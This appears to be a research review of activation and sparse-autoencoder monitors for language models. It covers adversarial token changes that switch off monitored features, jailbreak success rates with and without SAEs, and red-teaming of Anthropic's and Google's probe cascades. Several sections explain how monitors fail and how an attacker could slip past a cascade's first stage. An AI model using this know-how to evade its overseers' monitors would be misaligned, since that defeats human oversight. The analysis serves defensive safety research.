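The main reason for keeping monitors out of training is that developers can then use them as a held-out test, one the model has not been trained to pass. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having a hidden fault, and the monitor misses the fault 10% of the time and gives a false alarm 1% of the time. If the monitor raises no alarm, the chance of a fault falls to about 1.1%. If training against the monitor has raised its miss rate to 90%, the lack of an alarm looks the same to the developer but lowers the chance only to about 9.2%.

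Neel Nanda, in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* (2026), defends research on the opposite approach but leaves open whether developers should use it on frontier models. He argues that all training puts pressure on an imperfect measure of what people want, and that developers already accept this when they reward good-looking behaviour. Rewards based on a model's internal activity might help when behaviour is hard to judge from outside, such as when a model may have behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the final test, because he doesn't trust any existing lie detector.

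*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) offers some support for using monitors this way. The researchers trained three open models with probes as the only signal for good conduct, plus a penalty for drifting from the original model. Harmful behaviour remained high when the probes stayed fixed, even after they no longer flagged it, but behaviour improved when the researchers kept updating the probes as the model changed. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, Qwen3 14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

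Nanda had guessed that regularly retraining the probe would be riskier than keeping it fixed, because the model might end up with nothing that a simple probe could read. In these experiments, simple probes could still read the finished models. Probes trained from scratch on them had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty. Before training, the AUROCs were 0.88 and 0.89 for harmfulness and 0.99 for dishonesty.

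Those scores come from test examples of the same kind as the probes' training data, so they are weaker evidence of performance on unfamiliar cases. An AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 is also too low for a monitor on a large service. The improvement in harmfulness was partly superficial, because the models rarely refused outright. A large share of their replies to harmful requests were broken text, and in other cases they treated the request as an innocent one, such as a question about cooking. The paper also acknowledges that its jailbreak tests were not adapted to the new training.

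Goodfire took a different precaution in *Features as Rewards* (2026). It trained probes to imitate an expensive grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used their scores as rewards for fixing hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The probe that gives the reward reads the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes text from the model being trained. The model being trained can therefore change the score only by changing what it writes, not by rearranging its own activations, and outside checks can show whether the writing has become more accurate.

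According to Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, this arrangement kept working over billions of tokens of training, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the approach, but its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, said in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Don't Fight Backprop* that developers should not yet use such methods to train frontier models. He said they might spoil other people's plans to use interpretability as a test. His co-founder Dan Balsam advised against using them to reduce deception. Hallucinations are a safer target because a grader with web search can check the facts.

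Goodfire also suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. This would work only if training against the first set leaves the second intact, which Nanda lists as an open question. Two probes that rely on the same direction would probably fail together. A feature-based monitor and a raw-activation probe read the same activations, so a developer cannot assume that one independently checks the other.

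A monitor can also stop working after training that never used it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites deception probes whose average AUROC on unfamiliar subjects fell to 0.376, worse than guessing, after reinforcement learning that had not used them. In the paper's own experiments, probes trained only on models honestly following instructions scored near zero in some settings, while probes also trained on deceptive contexts scored 1.000. The activations still contained the information, but the first set of probes read it backwards. Developers therefore need to retest an activation monitor after every substantial round of training, whether or not that training used the monitor.

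## Do sparse features themselves stay stable when inputs are changed on purpose?

Changing only the input can also make a monitor's readings wrong. In the most direct test of this so far, changing one token of a short text often switched off a chosen feature or replaced most of the active ones. The test did not include a trained monitor, so it doesn't show that an attacker could evade one and still get harmful help. Several studies from 2026 seem to conflict with the one-token result, because adding an SAE made a model harder to attack or exposed the attack. But these studies used the SAE in different ways, and few of their attackers took it into account.

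### One changed token

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs with about 16,000 to 131,000 features on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. The texts were 5 to 30 tokens long and included harmful requests, business headlines, positive film reviews and sentences about the arts. The attacker had the weights of both the language model and the SAE, but could replace or add only one token.

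In some tests the aim was to change a text's features in any way possible. In others it was to make them resemble the features of an unrelated text, such as a harmless question. Li and colleagues tried both with single features, where success meant turning the feature on or off, and with the whole set of active features. To compare two sets, they took the *k* strongest features of each text, T(x) and T(x′), and calculated the share in common:

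overlap = |T(x) ∩ T(x′)| / k

Here *k* is the number of features active on the unrelated text. Li and colleagues ended every text with a short phrase prompting the model for the text's subject, and took all readings from the last token of that phrase.

On harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, changing one token reduced the feature overlap with the original text to roughly 20% to 30%. It could also nearly double the overlap with an unrelated text, from a starting value below 30%. The attacks could switch more than 60% of individually targeted features, and about 90% when trying to turn a feature off. They consistently failed only at activating a text's least active features, many of which probably never fire on any text. These figures are averages over all possible positions of the changed token, so an attacker who picked the best position would do better.

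Li and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini replace single words with synonyms. This harmless rewording reduced the overlap to between 66% and 73%, but it never switched any of the individual features they were tracking. A monitor that relies on a few strong features may therefore be robust to ordinary variation in wording but still vulnerable to deliberate changes.

### How much did the activations move?

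Li and colleagues report that their attacks changed the features without notably affecting the model's own activations. As evidence, they trained probes on the raw activations to recognise the subject of each collection of texts, such as whether a request was harmful. On the altered texts, the probes' miss rates rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and by at most 2.3 points for harmful requests, so a simple probe could still find the subject in the activations.

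This finding is narrower than it may sound, because the features cannot change unless the activation does. In the examples that Li and colleagues print, features that had ranked among the 16 strongest fell below 1,000th place, which suggests that the activation moved a lot along those features' directions. The probe measures a different direction, along which the activation moved little.

The attacks also targeted the features, not the probe. Aremu and colleagues found that raw-activation probes are vulnerable too when an attack targets them. So the comparison shows that an attack on features doesn't necessarily fool a probe, but it doesn't show that probes are harder to fool.

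### From a changed feature to a silent monitor

Li and colleagues did not directly test evasion, because they neither trained a monitor nor checked whether the altered requests still produced harmful replies. They used the number of changed tokens to estimate how much the meaning had changed, and supported this estimate with the probes and by reading the models' own summaries of some texts. But changing a single word can make a request for help with a crime harmless, in which case not flagging it would be correct.

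How much one feature matters depends on the monitor. In the invented fraud monitor, turning off the bank feature lowers the logit of an urgent message that claims to be from a bank from 2 to −1, so the monitor misses it. Suppose instead that a monitor has six related features, each with a weight of +1, and a bias of −2. When all six features are at 1, the logit is 4, and an attacker has to turn off four of them to avoid detection.

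Spreading the evidence across features helps less if one change can disturb many of them together. If each of the six features had a 75% chance of dropping out, in line with the overlap figures, and they dropped out independently, at least four would be lost 83% of the time. This is a rough estimate, because real features are not independent and those a monitor relies on may be stronger than average.

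Whether a change to the input hides a feature from a monitor also depends on how the monitor pools over tokens. A monitor that reads only the last token is close to the setup that Li and colleagues tested, but a max-pooling monitor misses a feature only if it is suppressed at every token. In a separate test, they turned off features with clear, consistent labels. Their printed examples use a different alteration for each word where the feature had fired, so a max-pooling monitor might still have detected the feature at another word.

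Li and colleagues conclude that without further processing, SAE features "might be ill-suited for applications in model monitoring and oversight". This warning is reasonable, but confirming it would still require an experiment with a monitor and a harmful reply. They also say their results are not a verdict against SAEs, and suggest using such attacks to find and filter out unreliable features.

### Why a small change can have a large effect

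The experiments do not identify the cause of the instability, but the way SAEs work suggests some candidates. One is the cut-off that makes the code sparse. The Gemma SAEs use a function called JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold θᵢ:

aᵢ = eᵢ · h + bᵢ

zᵢ = aᵢ if aᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

Here eᵢ is the feature's row of W_enc and bᵢ is its offset. If the threshold is 1 and aᵢ is 1.02, a shift of −0.03 takes the feature to 0. A linear probe's score would change only in proportion to the shift. In a TopK SAE, a feature can drop out even when its own value stays the same, if another feature overtakes it.

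Many small crossings of this kind could reduce the overlap a lot, because the overlap counts a feature that barely fires the same as one that fires strongly. But they cannot explain why some of the strongest features fell so far.

The formula also shows how a feature-based monitor resembles a probe. As long as the same features stay active, a logistic regression on one token's features has the logit

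s = constant + (Σ wᵢeᵢ) · h

where the sum covers the active features. This is a linear probe with the direction Σ wᵢeᵢ. Nothing in the formula makes that direction harder to attack than the direction an ordinary probe learns, and the feature-based score can also jump whenever a feature crosses its threshold.

Absorption, in which a narrow feature fires in place of a general one, is another likely cause, because it can lower the SAE's training loss. Suppose the activation on an algebra text is m + a, where m represents mathematics, a represents algebra, and the two are perpendicular directions of length 1. Two separate features, each with a value of 1, would add 2λ to the loss. A single feature pointing along m + a can rebuild the same activation with a value of √2, which adds only about 1.41λ. If algebra texts are always mathematics texts too, training favours the single feature.

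A general fraud feature could have similar gaps wherever a narrower feature covers one type of fraud. A detail that activates the narrow feature might then turn off the general one, even though the request is still fraudulent. A raw-activation probe can still detect the general direction, because m remains part of the activation. A feature-based monitor can close the gap by including the narrow feature, but only if the builder has examples of that type of fraud.

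Reconstruction error is a third way for content to disappear from the features. The features describe ĥ, but the model continues its computation from the full activation h. If a rewording moves part of a request's meaning into the residual h − ĥ, the features can activate less strongly even though h still contains all the information needed to answer.

### Running the model on the reconstruction

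An SAE can also change what the model computes. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted ready-made SAEs into language models without changing the models' weights. They replaced the activation h at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction ĥ, so later layers worked from ĥ and the residual h − ĥ was lost.

Saiyed and colleagues tested about 218 harmful requests per model with an automated attack that uses the target model's weights. The table shows how often the requests succeeded. "Transferred" means that they built the attack against the unmodified model and then tried it on the one with the SAE. In the adaptive column, they built it against the model with the SAE.

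| Model | No SAE, attacked | With SAE, transferred attack | With SAE, adaptive attack | With SAE, plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.2% | 7.1% | 23.9% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.3% | 9.2% | 38.1% | 1.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.8% | 38.5% | 41.5% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 22.5% | 14.2% | 26.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% | 10.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2% | 9.6% | 16.1% | 16.1% |

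The paper's main result is that the median attack success rate falls from 55% to 19%. One caption labels these figures as results for transferred attacks, but the table with the same figures labels them as results for adaptive attacks, which are built against the version under test. The table's label fits the results above better, since the median with an SAE is 20% for adaptive attacks and 14% for transferred ones.

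Some of the protection remains when the attacker accounts for the SAE, but the adaptive attack's measured success rates are probably too low. The adaptive attack did worse than plain requests on both Llama models and no better on Mistral. An attacker can always make a plain request, so these results reflect a failure to find a good attack more than a strong defence. If the attacker uses whichever of the three approaches works best on each model, the average success rate is 27% with an SAE, compared with 59% for the attacked models without one. A second automated attack adds little evidence, because it succeeded less often than plain requests even on the unmodified models.

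Saiyed and colleagues found that sparser SAEs gave more protection. In Gemma 2 9B, transferred attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time when about 11 features were active per token and 21.2% when about 310 were. They also succeeded less often with an SAE at layer 5 (0.9%) than with one at layer 35 (51.4%). But these comparisons cover only attacks transferred between the two versions of a model. The adaptive attack on Gemma 2 9B succeeded about four times as often as the transferred one, so the same pattern may not hold for an attacker who knows about the SAE.

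Saiyed and colleagues attribute this to the SAE acting as a bottleneck, which makes effective attacks harder to find. Their measurements on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B support this explanation, since the search made less progress with the SAE in place. A better search might find more effective attacks. When they ran the search three times as long, attacks built against the unmodified models became no more effective against the SAE-equipped ones. Attacks built against the SAE-equipped Llama model did become more effective on the unmodified one, rising from 24% to 64%. They do not report figures from the longer search for the adaptive case.

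There is also a mathematical reason why sparsity might help, at least in image classifiers. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) analyses classifiers that apply a projection W to an image x and then weight the results by u. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, the score changes by at most ε‖Wᵀu‖₁, where ‖Wᵀu‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of Wᵀu. A sparse projection, meaning one in which most of the weights are zero, can make this sum smaller. However, an SAE's code is mostly zero while its encoder weights are usually dense, so the same argument does not guarantee that an SAE is robust.

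The measured benefit also depends on which classifier scores the replies for harm. On existing jailbreak prompts, inserting an SAE reduced the average success rate from 23% to 16% under one classifier, but only from 45% to 41% under another. Some of the reduction may come from making the model less capable, since ĥ lacks part of the activation. Saiyed and colleagues report side effects as changes in how often plain harmful requests succeed, which doesn't show how well the model still handles ordinary work.

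### Steering against jailbreaks

CC-Delta, a method from Assogba and colleagues, compares SAE features on the words of a harmful request with and without a jailbreak around it. It selects the features that change consistently, then changes the model's activations to steer those features back towards their values on the plain request.

Unlike the insertion method, CC-Delta adds the SAE's reconstruction error back, so the model loses nothing to poor reconstruction. The whole intervention then reduces to

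h′ = h + v, where v = α Σ Δᵢdᵢ

The sum covers the selected features, Δᵢ is a feature's average difference between the plain and jailbroken requests, dᵢ is its direction, and α sets the strength. Because v is the same for every token, the operator can compute it in advance and run the defence without the SAE. The defence uses no feature readings at run time, so an attacker cannot defeat it by corrupting them.

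This may also explain why sparsity mattered so much in the insertion study but not here. Assogba and colleagues tried 13 SAEs of varying sparsity and found no consistent relation between sparsity and how well the defence worked.

They chose the features using five kinds of jailbreak and tested the defence on others. In one of these, a second language model revises the request over up to 20 turns in response to the target's replies. The table gives safety scores under that attack, where 1 means the target gave no harmful help. For both steering methods, it shows the best setting that lowered knowledge, instruction following and fluency by no more than 0.10 each. Dense steering computes the vector from raw activations.

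| Model | No defence | Dense steering | CC-Delta | Filter on replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

CC-Delta beat dense steering on every model, but most of the harmful help still got through. CC-Delta's scores rose to between 0.34 and 0.68 when Assogba and colleagues allowed a loss of up to 0.25. OpenAI's moderation service, the filter in the last column, did better at the smaller loss, although the comparison doesn't count any harmless replies it would block.

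The attack adapts to the target's replies, but without access to v. The paper leaves unclear whether the attacking model received replies from the defended model or only from the original. In the second case, the attack was only transferred to the defended model. Either way, these scores don't show how well CC-Delta would hold up against an attacker who knows v and designs an attack to counteract it.

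In the same study, all of the top 25 features selected for Llama 3.1 8B became weaker when a jailbreak surrounded the request, and only six still fired on any of the training examples. The method selects features that change, so this doesn't mean that jailbreaks weaken most features. It is still worrying for feature-based monitors, because one trained on plain harmful requests could easily come to rely on such features. These jailbreaks would then weaken its response, even though nobody designed them to.

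### Detecting altered images

An attacker can also mislead a model that accepts images by making small changes to a picture. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents a detector called SAEgis for the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B. It selects the 256 features that respond most to altered images compared with clean ones. For each new image, it calculates the average number of these features active per image token and raises an alarm if that average is above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold on clean images to give a false-positive rate of 2%.

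The strongest version of SAEgis combines SAEs from three layers. On familiar kinds of images, its F1 score was 97.3%, slightly below the 98.0% of a comparable detector that uses raw activations. When the researchers selected features on one kind of image and tested them on another, such as medical scans instead of everyday photographs, SAEgis's score fell much less, to 94.4%, compared with 82.2% for the raw-activation detector. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that, on these unfamiliar images, the average false-positive rate was about 8% for SAEgis, roughly four times the intended rate, and about 47% for the raw-activation detector.

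All the altered images came from three existing attack methods, none designed to avoid SAEgis. In some tests, the researchers chose the features using an older attack method and tested them on newer ones. Recall then fell by 47 percentage points for the single-layer version of SAEgis, but by only one point for the three-layer version. These tests measure how well SAEgis detects unfamiliar attacks, but the attackers knew nothing about the detector and got no feedback from it.

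Attack texts may activate similar features when attackers don't try to avoid detection. Saiyed and colleagues measured the similarity between two texts as the number of strong features they share divided by the number strong in either. The average was 0.36 between two attack texts and 0.33 between two random texts, but only 0.09 between an attack text and a random one. A feature-based monitor could probably tell the two groups apart, though an attacker could make that harder.

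*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* tested whether the size of the reconstruction error, a natural measure of content that the features miss, could be used to detect altered images. It found negligible differences between clean and altered images.

### Reading the model or changing it

Li and colleagues and SAEgis both use the SAE only to read the model's activations. The model computes its reply from h, and the features are calculated separately and don't affect the reply. To fool such a monitor, an attacker needs an activation that still leads to a harmful reply but produces harmless-looking features. The attacker can exploit the SAE's thresholds, absorbed features and reconstruction error to find one. SAEgis did well because the attacks it was tested on were meant to mislead the model, not the SAE.

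When the SAE is part of the computation, the later layers receive ĥ, which is computed only from the features, so changing the features also changes the information the model has about the request. Automated attacks often depend on precise details of the activation and can fail if the SAE alters or drops them. Unstable features can therefore weaken a monitor but also hinder an attack on the model, so lower attack success rates with an inserted SAE are not evidence that a monitor can rely on its features.

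An operator could in principle combine the two roles by inserting the SAE and monitoring its features. The request could then influence later layers only through those features, so an attacker could not hide content in the reconstruction error. Absorption could still mislead a classifier that used only some of the features, and the model would run on an imperfect copy of its activations for every user. None of these studies tests such a monitor.

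## How have activation monitors in real products fared against red-teamers?

Some AI companies already run activation monitors on real traffic. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published detailed tests of theirs, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) respectively. Both companies use raw-activation probes, so their results are only indirect evidence about sparse features, and both papers mention SAE features only as other people's research. OpenAI's monitoring also begins with what the company calls activation probes. Its researchers tried SAEs for this purpose in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, but only as an experiment. Rakuten's filter for personal data does use sparse features, but its published tests used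 ordinary messages, not attempts to evade it.

The evidence is still relevant, because pooling, long inputs and thresholds pose the same problems for a feature-based monitor as for a probe. But the feature-based monitor's accuracy under attack could be quite different, especially if its features are easy to disrupt.

### From reading text to reading activations

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers were two language models fine-tuned to recognise help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One checked the user's input and the other checked the reply. Attackers got past both with exchanges in which each half looked harmless on its own. Cunningham and colleagues found that such disguises also make it harder for the model to give a good answer. One disguise cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. The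 difference suggests that attackers could find other disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

Anthropic therefore switched to an exchange classifier, a single language model that reads each reply together with the request. To save computing power, it then built a cascade in which a small language model screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. In the latest version, a linear probe on Claude's activations replaces the small model. The probe adds almost no computation because Claude already produces the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a language model with 4 billion parameters.

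The probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is replying, and passes about 5.5% of them to a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the two logits:

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_text

It refuses the exchange if z is above a threshold. The probe's own threshold can be low, because passing a harmless exchange to the text classifier uses some computing power but does not affect the user. In a month-long shadow deployment, which normally means that the monitor scores real traffic without acting on it, the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Out of a million such queries, it would examine about 55,000 more closely and refuse about 500.

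### Scoring an unfinished reply

Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score a reply while Claude is still writing it. If two exchanges open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one goes on to ask about a weapon, ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 on the shared opening. That is far too high for a harmless question, and it happens because one of the two exchanges is labelled "harmful".

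Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's logit over the last 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot raise an alarm by itself. They then use this average, z̄ₜ, to decide how much the loss at each token counts:

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / T) / Σᵤ exp(z̄ᵤ / T)

With T = 1, the value they used, a token with an average logit of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with an average logit of −4. The probe is therefore barely penalized for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, which is appropriate because a single flag ends the reply.

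In tests on Claude Sonnet 4, the averaging and the weighting each made attacks less successful, and they worked best together. Reading all the model's layers also worked better than reading only some. About 1.4% of some 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts succeeded against the best probe, with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. That probe beat the small text classifier from the earlier cascade and nearly matched the larger one, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

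Neither change to the training requires raw activations, so a builder could train a feature-based monitor the same way. Cunningham and colleagues did not try this.

### Why the probe and the text classifier make different mistakes

On the recorded jailbreaks, combining the probe with the larger text classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two text classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with the larger text classifier's scores than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other.

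A lower correlation makes averaging more useful. If two monitors have errors with the same standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

σ √((1 + ρ) / 2)

With ρ = 0.9, averaging reduces the typical error by less than 3%, and with ρ = 0.5 it does so by 13%.

Cunningham and colleagues say only that the probe seems to use complementary signals, but a plausible explanation is that probes and text classifiers have different weaknesses. A text classifier has to interpret an exchange by itself, and it is usually smaller than the model it protects, so an attacker may find a disguise that the large model understands and the classifier does not. To answer the disguised request, the large model must still represent the real one somewhere in its activations, where a probe can read it. Kramár and colleagues cite earlier work that supports this, in which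 probes defended better than language models against requests in cipher. However, a probe can only add up fixed directions in the activations. A chemistry lesson may look much like a weapons request along those directions, while a language model that reads the text can take account of the difference.

The weighted sum takes advantage of this. Suppose the refusal threshold is 0 and a disguise has lowered the text classifier's logit to −2. If the probe's logit is 3, the combined score is 0.75 and the system still refuses. To avoid refusal, the attacker would also have to lower the probe's logit below about 1.6.

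However, the recorded attempts probably make the probe look better than it is. They came from earlier human red-teaming, presumably against systems that used only text classifiers, so the red-teamers would have had no reason to look for activations that fooled a probe. Attackers who faced both a probe and a text classifier might find attacks that fool both, which would make the two monitors' errors more closely correlated.

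### What Anthropic's red-teamers knew and found

Anthropic tested each version of the system by offering people a top reward of $25,000 to $35,000 for a jailbreak that worked on eight questions about weapons. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The table shows the results and the running costs relative to the original pair of classifiers.

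| System | Computing cost | Real traffic refused | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the version with the probe. They averaged more than 110 attempts an hour, so many of them probably used scripts. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no attack got the model to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail.

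The system with the probe clearly uses less compute, but it's unclear whether it is more robust. At the text-only cascade's rate, red-teamers would have found an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one is weak evidence that the probe made the system safer. Test conditions also changed between versions. Before testing the text-only cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and began giving red-teamers sample questions with their grading criteria. The systems guarded different Claude models, too.

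The red-teamers could see the protected model's response to each request, so they could adapt their attacks, but only in a limited way. Once an exchange reached the second stage, a refusal was based on the combined score, so the red-teamers could not tell from it how much the probe had contributed. Cunningham and colleagues do not say whether the red-teamers knew that the system included a probe, and they do not mention any access to its scores, weights or training data.

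The test was probably harder on the system than real use in one respect, because Anthropic paid the red-teamers to keep trying, while someone who keeps asking about weapons from an ordinary account can lose the account. It was easier in another, because an attack that obtained full answers to five of the questions would not count as a high-risk vulnerability, though a real attacker may need only one answer.

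Paid volunteers may also miss jailbreaks that specialists can find. Nobody in the reward programme found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions from the text-only cascade, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues report no comparable result for the version with the probe, so the evidence on that version comes mainly from the reward programme. They also found that software faults around the classifiers could let attacks through, which improving the probe would not prevent.

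### Google's long-context problem

Google DeepMind's probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to separate from harmless traffic because defenders ask about the same vulnerabilities as attackers and much of the remaining traffic is ordinary programming. The probes read activations from a single middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and cover only the user's input, while Anthropic's system also takes the reply into account.

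Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, which makes the choice between average and maximum pooling much harder. A harmful request of 200 tokens barely changes an average over 900,000, while taking the maximum gives the probe 900,000 chances to raise a false alarm. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so Kramár and colleagues looked for a pooling method that a probe could learn on short prompts and apply to long ones.

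Their designs first pass each activation through a small neural network, which gives a vector yₜ for each token. An attention probe weights every token in the prompt and takes one average. MultiMax, a design of their own, uses several learned directions vₖ and adds up the highest score for each one:

s = Σₖ maxₜ (vₖ · yₜ)

The design they chose for further tests combines the two ideas. It takes an attention-weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and then uses the highest of these averages:

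mₜ = Σ aᵤ (v · yᵤ) / Σ aᵤ, where u runs from t − 9 to t

s = maxₜ mₜ

Here aᵤ is the attention weight of token u. The formula shows only one of the probe's ten directions, v. A harmful passage can raise the score wherever it appears, but a single odd token usually has less effect because the probe averages it with its neighbours.

The table compares this design with simpler probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the requests. "Moving average" means the highest value of a running average of the scores. The column for rewritten attacks gives results on a set that Google calls adaptive red teaming.

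| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
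| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The linear and attention probes that average over the whole prompt miss almost all long attacks. The moving average catches nearly all of them but also flags 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The selected probe avoids both problems and does nearly as well on long prompts as the attention probe trained on them.

Ten-token averages might also help a feature-based monitor with long prompts, at least for features that stay active over several neighbouring tokens.

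### An "adaptive" test set with little feedback

The selected probe missed 8.6% of short attacks and 42.5% of the rewritten ones. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each harmful request once, without receiving a score from the probe or being able to revise its attempt. The higher miss rate therefore doesn't show how the probe would fare against an attacker who knows it.

Google had earlier tuned the rewriting model's instructions automatically, which raised its success rate from 20% to 26%. An attempt counted as successful only if it passed a monitor and also produced a harmful reply. The paper does not name the monitor, so the attacks may have been tuned against one of the probes in the table. The set is therefore a slightly harder test than an ordinary static one, but much easier than a search against the selected probe.

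Kramár and colleagues first tried a more adaptive procedure, in which the attacking model had up to ten turns and learned after each one whether it had passed the monitor and whether the reply was harmful. It did no better than if it had repeated its first attempt ten times, so they dropped the extra turns. The lack of improvement could mean that the monitor was hard to learn about, but it could equally mean that the attacking model used the feedback poorly.

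Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many rewritten attacks as the selected probe, partly because it flags more inputs. It flagged 14.1% of harmless short questions about security, compared with 6.7% for the probe. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged the same share of these questions as the probe and missed 33.9% of the rewritten attacks. The selected probe did better than Flash on publicly known jailbreaks, missing 2.4% compared with 8.7%, so here too the probe and the text classifier miss different kinds of attacks.

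The threshold affects the probe's result just as much. Google chose each threshold by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. In another test, Kramár and colleagues gave misses a fifth of their previous weight. With the same probe design, false alarms on ordinary short prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.21%, and misses on the rewritten attacks rose to 69.6%. Even 0.21% is about four times the share of traffic that Anthropic's system refuses, although the two companies measured different kinds of traffic.

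Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and cite research arguing that doing so may be impossible. Their findings have still helped Google deploy probes in public versions of Gemini. The published figures are for the experimental probes and do not cover red-teaming of the deployed ones.

### The weak point of a cascade

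Google also tested a cascade that uses the probe's decision when its score is very low or very high and sends the remaining prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower estimated error than either monitor alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt. The margins of error are wide, so the cost saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

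In both companies' cascades, an exchange that scores low enough on the probe never reaches the text classifier, so the cascade misses every harmful exchange that scores that low. Suppose the probe flags or passes on 98% of ordinary attacks and the text classifier catches 95% of those. The cascade then catches about 93%. If an attacker learns to get past the probe 90% of the time, the cascade catches at most 10% of that attacker's attempts, however good the text classifier is.

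A low first threshold makes this harder for the attacker. To avoid Anthropic's text classifier, an exchange has to stay out of the 5.5% of traffic that the probe scores as most suspicious. If a probe worked alone and flagged 0.05%, the attacker would only have to stay out of the top 0.05%. But neither company reports a test in which attackers used the probe's own scores to try to get past the first stage. The success rate of such attacks is the most informative figure missing for both companies.

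### OpenAI's internal monitoring

OpenAI uses a longer cascade to monitor its own AI agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers as activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. The main concern is misconduct by the model itself, such as leaving its assigned environment.

According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI accepts some false alarms from the probes to catch as many risks as possible. It also sends a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag to the next layer. This partly fixes the weak point of a cascade, because if an agent has learned to slip past the probes, each harmful episode still has a 5% chance of reaching the reviewing model. With 60 episodes, selected independently, the chance that at least one reaches it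 is about 95%. The sample also helps OpenAI estimate what the probes miss, because each problem in it represents about 20 in all the unflagged traffic.

Two kinds of traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model: frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which OpenAI trains its most capable models, and internal use of Codex, its programming agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which might mean that they would flag too much of this traffic to be a useful filter. Skipping a lightweight filter would also make sense where a missed problem could do the most harm.

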